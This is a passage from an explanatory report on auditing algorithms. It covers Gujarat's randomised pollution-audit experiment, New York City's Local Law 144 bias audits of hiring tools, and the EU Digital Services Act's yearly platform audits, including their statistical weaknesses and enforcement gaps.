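An auditor who reported a high reading under the old system could lose that client and deter others. The new system prevented the factory from dismissing the auditor or bargaining over the fee, and a college might expose a false reading.

Higher pay can't explain much by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have taken the larger fee and kept inventing numbers. The higher fee made honest work affordable, and perhaps gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

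Factories had reason to care about honest reports because the regulator punished violators. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. But it used its harshest measures, closure warnings and disconnection, less than 10% of the time against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with more than 70% of the time against plants at over ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate audit, which fits the finding that only the worst polluters cleaned up.

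The same project tested more frequent government inspections. According to its summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor can pocket the higher fee or take a bribe. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins clients even with some checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

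Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. It probably helped, because their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when it began, with no such jump under the old system. However, the researchers had also just shown auditors how they scored on the first year's readings, which may have had a separate effect.

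Evidence on how auditors are assigned also comes from Italy, which in 2011 began replacing town auditors chosen by mayors with auditors drawn at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that budget surpluses and debt repayments improved. The effect was largest where mayors had been most likely to control their auditors, and it was also larger where the auditors had more expertise.

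Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm doesn't pay them. That claims more than the experiment showed, and Gujarat itself later put less weight on who pays. Since 2015 the state has assigned auditors at random by computer, but factories again pay for the audits, at a fixed price. Paying gives a factory little influence over its auditor when it can't choose the auditor or change the fee.

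The state's regulator had also approved repeat measurements, but 3ie found that by 2019 its officials were still only reading the reports. No plant in the experiment had random assignment without repeat measurements, so we can't tell from it how well this cheaper version works. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but left their rules unchanged. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of August 2025 do provide for random assignment, but says they are unlikely to achieve much without capable auditors, enforcement and funding.

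### How other fields keep auditors honest

Most audit systems don't assign auditors at random, and rely on other safeguards. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare American systems in finance, medicine, environmental protection and other fields. Set beside Gujarat, two of them show how much the arrangements vary:

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|
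| American company accounts | The company | A national oversight board |
| American nursing homes | The state, which sends its own inspectors | Government |
| Gujarat factories, old system | The factory | The pollution regulator, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat factories, experiment | A random draw | Engineering colleges, by repeating measurements |

American companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, much as Gujarat's factories did. The energy company Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting, and overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. An auditor may not help prepare the accounts it audits, the partner in charge must change periodically, and regulators can bar auditors who break the rules. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, auditors whom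 the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. Oversight may offset some of the harm from letting clients choose their auditors, though this study was not a randomised experiment.

Medical and environmental regulators often decide who may audit. California's air regulator accredits the bodies that verify companies' greenhouse gas reports each year. Medical device makers can satisfy several countries' regulators through a single audit programme, which oversees its auditing organisations. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every system where the audited company chose and paid an outside auditor.

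The evidence that formal qualifications improve the work is weaker. Several studies found that stricter licensing made no difference to the quality of accountants, and another found the same for dental care. Training has better support. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. Raji and colleagues therefore favour training and accreditation for AI auditors over state licences, which they expect would reduce the supply of auditors.

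Every system in their survey gives auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI often have none. But access doesn't guarantee that auditors see normal conditions. PwC's audits of factory working conditions missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Gujarat's audits had the same weakness even in the experiment, because auditors arranged their visits in advance.

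Developers can give auditors access without handing over their models. For its face-recognition tests, NIST has companies run their models through a special interface. Raji and colleagues suggest similar controlled access for vetted auditors.

Auditors may also need protection from the companies they examine. Facebook sent a legal demand to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. Raji and colleagues propose professional standards that would define when auditors have legal immunity and remove the credentials of auditors who sell a company's secrets. They offer little evidence on how well such protection works in other fields. Random assignment protects paid auditors from losing the client, at least for the length of the contract.

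### A reading, a limit and a regulator

Pollution is unusually easy to audit because the auditor can take a reading, the law sets a limit, and the regulator can close the plant. Many AI audits have no equivalent measurement, legal limit or enforcement power.

Some AI measurements are easier to repeat than pollution readings. A second auditor with the same hiring records can recalculate an impact ratio exactly, while a factory's smoke varies from day to day. Unannounced checks on a random sample of such audits should therefore work well. But honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, so a bonus for accuracy on that question would reward auditors for guessing the checker's opinion. The checker could still find out whether the auditor ran the tests she reported and read the documents she cited.

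Random assignment is not enough without a legal limit to audit against. An auditor drawn at random but given ORCAA's narrow task would have missed HireVue's custom tests too, so whoever assigns AI auditors would also have to set the scope and criteria.

The lack of a strong regulator is harder to make up for. Gujarat's auditors also became more truthful about plants just over the limit, but those plants hardly changed, because the regulator seldom punished them severely. More accurate AI audits might likewise change little if nobody can act on them. Publishing the results can sometimes take the place of a regulator, as it did for the face-analysis companies.

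The case against letting clients choose their auditors extends beyond pollution. Raji and colleagues cite similar findings for credit ratings and car inspections, where owners favour lenient garages. AI companies can usually replace an auditor they dislike, and X has already changed its auditor under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Some proposals would instead have a public body license or assign auditors for advanced models.

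Assigning auditors at random every year would probably work badly for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and the Italian results suggest drawing only from experts. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but very few firms anywhere could examine a frontier model. Each of those few might hope to sell the developer other services later, no matter who assigned the audit. Garages that test car emissions are more likely to pass cars that should fail when they have more to sell to the owners, so a ban on AI auditors selling other services to developers may also be needed.

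## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools. Unlike Gujarat's pollution rules, it sets no limit on bias for auditors to check against. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded in the first months of enforcement, no government had previously required bias audits of commercial software.

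### Tools, auditors and penalties

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and published the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules cover software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank, label or make recommendations about job applicants or employees up for promotion. They apply only if the employer relies on nothing but the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

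An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% doesn't need an audit, but an employer that uses the same software with the weights reversed does.

The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York office, and to remote jobs attached to one. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to common questions, explains that the law covers screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied. The law doesn't require an audit when an employer uses software to search a database of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply.

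The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement. An auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure it was done. Since the employer or vendor chooses and hires the auditor, these are second-party audits, even though the law calls the auditor independent.

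Employers must post a summary of the audit's results in the jobs section of their website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the figures for each group, the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice explains how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

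Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and range from $500 to $1,500 after that, with each day counting as a separate violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. They add that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement, so the total penalty for breaking it is uncertain.

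The law sets no pass mark and, according to DCWP's guide, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three grounds: no audit, no published summary and no notice.

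The rules include a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women do only a third as well as the most successful group. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate, or the share who advance, divided by that of the most successful group:

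$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.80$$

The tool is at the four-fifths threshold and would fall below it if only 39 women advanced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Neither a ratio of 0.78 nor one of 0.82 settles whether a tool illegally discriminates.

A full audit under New York's rules contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The pymetrics audit left out the combinations. Some combinations contain very few people. In another of DCWP's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

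Because those 17 women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor could leave out their ratio. She would have to justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides later who advances. For these, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that employers seldom set the cutoff at the median. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are in the top half, the ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, then men advance at a rate of 16% and women at 4%, a ratio of 0.25.

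Researchers at the audit firm Holistic AI criticised the metric in 2023, before enforcement began. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the researchers proposed alternatives that would depend less on how the scores are distributed and take more account of the employer's cut-off. Holistic AI went on to do many of the published audits, so opposition to the law is unlikely to have been its motive. DCWP's rules set a minimum, and auditors may also report results for other cut-offs, but they have little reason to do extra work that might embarrass a client.

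### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

DCWP keeps no public collection of the audits, so anyone who wants to see them has to search employers' websites one by one. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, search the websites of 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

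Wright and colleagues refused to conclude that the other 95% of employers were breaking the law, even though these rates are low for a city where automated hiring tools are reportedly common. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have put the report on a page the students didn't find, or have had an audit done and then decided that publishing it was too risky. The public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because only the employer knows whether the law covers its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

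The term describes what the public knows, so it doesn't excuse employers, some of whom may well be breaking the law. It means researchers can't measure how many employers fail to comply, only how many do.

Employers also have reasons not to publish audit results. A published ratio of 0.70 could attract a federal investigation or help a rejected applicant who sues, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties. An employer with a good result risks much less by posting it. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that employers' discretion may explain why the audits they found looked so favourable. According to Gerchick and colleagues' account of the study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.80.

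Industry lobbying helped shape the definition that gives employers this discretion. Gerchick and colleagues report that a 2024 study led by Groves examined public comments on the draft rules and found that lobbying had influenced which tools the law covers and helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues made a much larger collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports by 11 auditors. Many reports covered several tools or types of job, so there were 116 separate audits in total. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%.

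Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had already called for more thorough audits of such tools. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check the numbers. They probably missed some audits, and one report disappeared from its website before they could save a proper copy.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This seems to contradict the 96% of favourable ratios in the earlier study, but the two figures count different things. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, then about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio:

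$$1 - 0.96^{23} \approx 0.61$$

The ratios in one audit aren't independent, but the calculation shows that both findings can be true. It also shows why a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, particularly for a group of 17 people. Gerchick and colleagues treated the results by sex, by race and by combined group as separate sets, and found a low ratio in 23% of the sets, none of which compared applicants by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had done less than four-fifths as well as a group of white applicants. The rest had no clear pattern.

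So the law has brought some unflattering numbers into the open, which is more than most voluntary audits have done.

Some of the published ratios are wrong under the law, which defines each ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. No ratio should therefore exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, because their auditors used a different group as the benchmark. This error raises the ratios and makes the tool look less biased. If the most successful group has a rate of 60% and the auditor uses a group with a rate of 50% as the benchmark, a group with a rate of 45% gets a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.75.

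The reports also left out basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for, but the law lets employers omit that information.

### What missing data can hide

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors from guessing it or inferring it with software. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. In several, more than half of the applicants were left out of the calculation for this reason.

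Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could change a result. Take a group with *a* applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants of unknown race. In the worst case for the group, all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. In the best case, all *x* belong to it and the tool selected them all. The group's true selection rate must lie between the two:

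$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most successful group gives the range for the impact ratio.

In DCWP's sample audit, a good test case, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). Another 250 people, whose race or sex is unknown, appear in a note underneath. For simplicity, the table treats race as missing for all 250 and keeps the white selection rate fixed.

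| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the sample audit | 170 of 390 | 0.84 |
| All were Black and none was selected | 170 of 640 | 0.51 |
| All were Black and all were selected | 420 of 640 | 1.27 |
| 22 were Black and none of those was selected | 170 of 412 | 0.798 |

The published ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, but it would fail if 22 of the 250 applicants were rejected Black applicants.

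The missing data can hide a failure here only if people who didn't state their race did much worse than those who did. Black applicants are about 15% of those whose race is known, and the same share of the 250 would be about 38 people. The ratio would fall below 0.80 only if the tool had selected six or fewer of those 38 (at most 16%), compared with 44% of the other Black applicants.

Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group. Gerchick and colleagues concede that this is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, that share would be 28%.

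Auditors could easily narrow this range by reporting the tool's selection rate for the 250 people left out. The tool assessed them too, so someone has that figure. If the rate is about half, as it was for the rest, a hidden failure is much less plausible. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the rate, but the law requires only the number of people left out.

### Pooled data and invented data

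A vendor may give the auditor records from many employers. Each of these employers can then rely on the audit, no matter how little of the data came from its own hiring. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on the audit without contributing data.

Pooling employers' data can hide a bad result at one company. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 of each, while the tenth advances 50 men and only 30 women, a ratio of 0.60. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women advance, and all ten employers can post a ratio of 0.96. The employers may also have used the tool for different jobs, which the rules allow.

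Gerchick and colleagues found what looks like pooling. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, four companies with little in common, had posted audits of HireVue's tools, all done by DCI Consulting, that seemed to share the same underlying results. The researchers could not establish the reason, and the rules would permit pooling, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell whether the numbers describe JetBlue's applicants.

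If there aren't enough real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant", and it set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores produce similar results for every group, so such an audit would show little disparity even if the tool rejected every woman. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

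Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the audit reports used real records and a minority used test data. They couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Readers have to look closely to notice the difference. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

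Auditors who worked under the law said in interviews for the study led by Groves that they had difficulty getting the data they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues. One reason is that the employer hires the auditor, while the vendor usually holds the training data and runs the software. The auditors also worried that the vague rules would let less scrupulous competitors pick convenient data, or follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the random scores suggest that their worry was justified.

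### One problem or seventeen

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the bias audit law. She said it had received few complaints and would continue with "an education-first approach".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The review called the enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations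 at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. DCWP declined to investigate the potential violations all fully, so we don't know how many were real, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. DCWP had not followed its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help, although the office was available for this purpose.

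The 32 companies that DCWP checked came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, so the sample could not include employers that had ignored the law completely.

For everyone else, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints. But its guide asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, and an applicant who never received a notice will rarely know either. The Comptroller's staff also called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

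DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first point is not very reassuring given Wright and colleagues' study, because a missing audit isn't evidence of non-compliance until somebody asks the employer how it uses its tools. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to go looking for violations, while the Comptroller concluded that it had that power but rarely used it.

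The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about.

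### Enforcement in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, a month after the agency made these promises. He appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead DCWP. Hiring tools were not among the first priorities. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes two early orders from the mayor, one against hidden fees and one against subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

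In late August, New York City was apparently still doing little to enforce Local Law 144. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to assume they were safe, because the city's enforcement agency could quickly get stricter if it followed the Comptroller's advice.

In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and listed decisions by algorithm among Levine's early interests. It advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also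 orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

All this makes enforcement more likely, though law firms' warnings need some discounting because the firms earn money from clients who fear an investigation. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in mid-2025, and it remains unclear whether DCWP fined anyone under it in 2026. A few fines for missing audits would show employers that the agency was checking. Employers would still have no reason to fear a fine for ignoring a low ratio, since DCWP can't punish them for an audit's results.

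### Has an audit changed a hiring tool?

The law's supporters hoped that publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers and vendors would then switch to fairer ones, which the law itself did not require. This works only if applicants can find the audit, understand it and have the option of applying elsewhere. Wright and colleagues found that their students had difficulty finding and understanding the audits.

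Neither Gerchick and colleagues nor the accounts of the Comptroller's review describe an employer or vendor that changed or dropped a tool because of an audit. Some may have responded in ways that would leave no public trace. A vendor that saw a ratio of 0.60 in a draft could have retrained its model before the final audit. An employer could have stopped using a tool to avoid publishing the result, or kept the tool but given its score less weight so that the law no longer covered it.

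The published audits can't show whether the tools improved either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, and an audit of old data can't detect a later improvement. The rest rarely gave a version number or any other sign of whether the vendor had changed the tool. If an impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the tool might have improved, but different people might also have applied, or the vendor might have pooled data from different employers.

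Raji and Buolamwini could repeat the test of face-analysis products, but nobody can repeat the audits of New York's hiring tools from the published summaries. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, identify the version, and keep all earlier reports online in a standard format. These steps would make the audits much easier to find and compare, but they would not end null compliance while employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them. To end it, the city would have to extend the law to every tool that scores applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score.

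Two states have since adopted rules that don't require bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, whatever the employer intended. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows other parts of New York City's law. Employers there will have to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. If someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer had tested the tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to test it.

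## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an outside audit at least once a year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates those that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Wikipedia, Amazon and Pornhub. These companies can't avoid an audit as easily as an employer in New York, which can decide for itself that its hiring tool doesn't need one. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designation in court and lost, though both have appealed.

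Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine, in August 2026. They have until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The first platforms to be designated published their audits about 19 months later, and on the same timetable ChatGPT's first audit would appear in early 2028.

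### What Article 37 requires

The platform chooses, contracts and pays the auditor, so these are second-party audits, although the Digital Services Act (DSA) calls the auditor independent. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may do a platform's DSA audits for more than ten years in a row. But the firm that audits a platform's accounts may also do its DSA audit.

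The auditor has to check whether the platform complies with dozens of duties. Some are simple, such as giving users a contact address. Others concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Platforms have to explain the main factors behind the recommendations and offer a version that doesn't profile the user. They also have to report how they use software to moderate content and how often it makes mistakes. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including their algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children.

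The EU's scheme is probably the largest compulsory one for auditing algorithms so far, by number of people affected. Its auditors examine algorithms that rank and remove posts for tens of millions of people per platform. New York's law has produced more audits, but each concerns a tool that an employer uses on its own applicants. The EU's auditors are also legally entitled to unusually good access, because platforms must give them all relevant data, including data on the algorithms.

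Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels that accountants use. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, described it as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". The Commission kept this standard despite objections recounted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. Google objected that auditors would apply it inconsistently in such a new field, and Booking.com argued that other industries generally reserve it for things they can count.

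For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a conclusion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform must publish a reply explaining what it will do or why it refuses. The platform must also publish the audit within three months of receiving it, though it may redact confidential parts.

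A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, but the Commission can open an investigation, accept binding promises from the platform or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. This gives the scheme a far stronger regulator than New York's, if the Commission uses its powers.

### Better scores, the same overall opinions

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024 and 23 did so a year later. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds:

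| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The overall opinions barely changed, because failing one of dozens of duties is enough for a negative opinion. In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and only Snapchat received a positive one with comments. The auditor gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram. Temu and XNXX.com had not published their audits by December 2025, so KPMG left them out.

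The ratings of individual duties did improve. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which relies on KPMG's figures, calls this "measurable improvements in compliance". Some of the gain probably does reflect better compliance. In the second round, no platform failed a duty on explaining or adjusting its recommender system. KPMG also found that platforms often introduced improvements, such as support for more languages, halfway through an audit year, so the full benefit may not show until the next audit.

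Wikipedia went from no negative ratings in 2024 to the highest share of any platform in 2025, and auditors also failed more platforms on how they handle users' complaints, so auditors did not simply become more lenient across the board. Platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to the content they reported and how they could appeal. Auditors rated this duty negatively in 43% of the reports.

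But the ratings can also improve when auditors judge fewer duties. KPMG's three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they must leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. Suppose an auditor checks 100 duties and rates 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. The next year nothing changes at the platform, but the auditor declines to judge six of the 11 failures. The remaining 94 ratings are 77% positive and 5% negative, which is similar to the improvement that KPMG measured.

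This example shows only that skipped duties can distort the count. Auditors had already declined to judge some duties in 2024, so the trend depends on how many more they skipped in 2025, and which ones. Four of the 23 platforms were also new. A fairer comparison would follow the original 19 and count unjudged duties separately. KPMG, which is rating its own work and its competitors', found that auditors did not describe their testing methods consistently in the reports. Its figures are consistent with modest progress, mostly in things a company can document, but they can't show whether recommender systems have become less harmful.

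### Does the switch do anything?

Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several options for their recommendations to let users choose between them at any time. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested this duty in four reports from the first round:

| Service | Auditor | Reported test |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options |
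| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Checked that the options existed and that users could easily reach them |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked properly throughout the period |

A platform whose switch for turning off personalised recommendations did nothing would pass the test that EY described for Facebook. It would probably fail the YouTube test, though EY did not report how much the recommendations had changed in that test. EY therefore tested the same duty in two ways that could lead to opposite conclusions.

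KPMG, which audited TikTok, was the most open about what it could not establish. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims without supporting statistics. If that pattern holds, a less thorough auditor gives a platform a better chance of a positive conclusion.

They found similar differences in the audits of advertising to children. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. EY wrote that YouTube could tell minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, reasonable certainty was based on the age users had entered themselves, so a 12-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth would count as an adult.

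The study covers only the public versions of four reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and Solarova and colleagues could not check whether the auditors had done what they reported. They recommend that auditors create artificial accounts that behave like, say, a teenager, and record what the platform shows them. An earlier study they cite found that TikTok had explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. However, small choices such as the length of a session can change the results from artificial accounts.

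Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" in its YouTube audit, and that KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. The accounting firms examined algorithms only as far as they thought a particular duty required. The Commission's detailed rules require auditors to test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel thinks that research, press coverage and whistleblowers had already given auditors plenty of reason for doubt.

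### Eight passes for one advertising duty

Influencers who are paid to promote a product have to tell their viewers. Article 26(2) requires platforms to give them a way to do so and to make the disclosure clearly visible. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared the first audits of this duty at eight social media platforms. EY did five of the audits, and Deloitte, KPMG and FTI did one each. All eight platforms passed.

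The only step common to all eight audits was asking the platform's managers or responsible staff how the system worked. Seven platforms had a button or menu for disclosing paid content, and their auditors all tried to find it. Five checked whether other users could see the resulting label, and two checked whether it appeared in other EU languages. Only Deloitte, in its audit of LinkedIn, reported its sample size, which was one video.

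EY seems to have examined Pinterest's labels for advertisers but overlooked the separate label for influencers, which Pinterest promotes on its help pages. X had no such tool and expected people to type a hashtag such as #ad. FTI still rated it "positive with comments".

Annabell's group had found in earlier research that the disclosure tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were hard to find or see. The Act doesn't define how visible a label must be, and none of the auditors proposed a minimum, so her group and the auditors may have applied different standards. But because the auditors didn't state their standards, readers can't tell from the eight passes which platform handles disclosure well.

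### Why X's second audit was milder

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, partly over its duties on systemic risk. FTI began X's first audit three months later, with a team that included former regulators and a machine-learning specialist. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, according to Albert's article *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* for the DSA Observatory, a University of Amsterdam research project.

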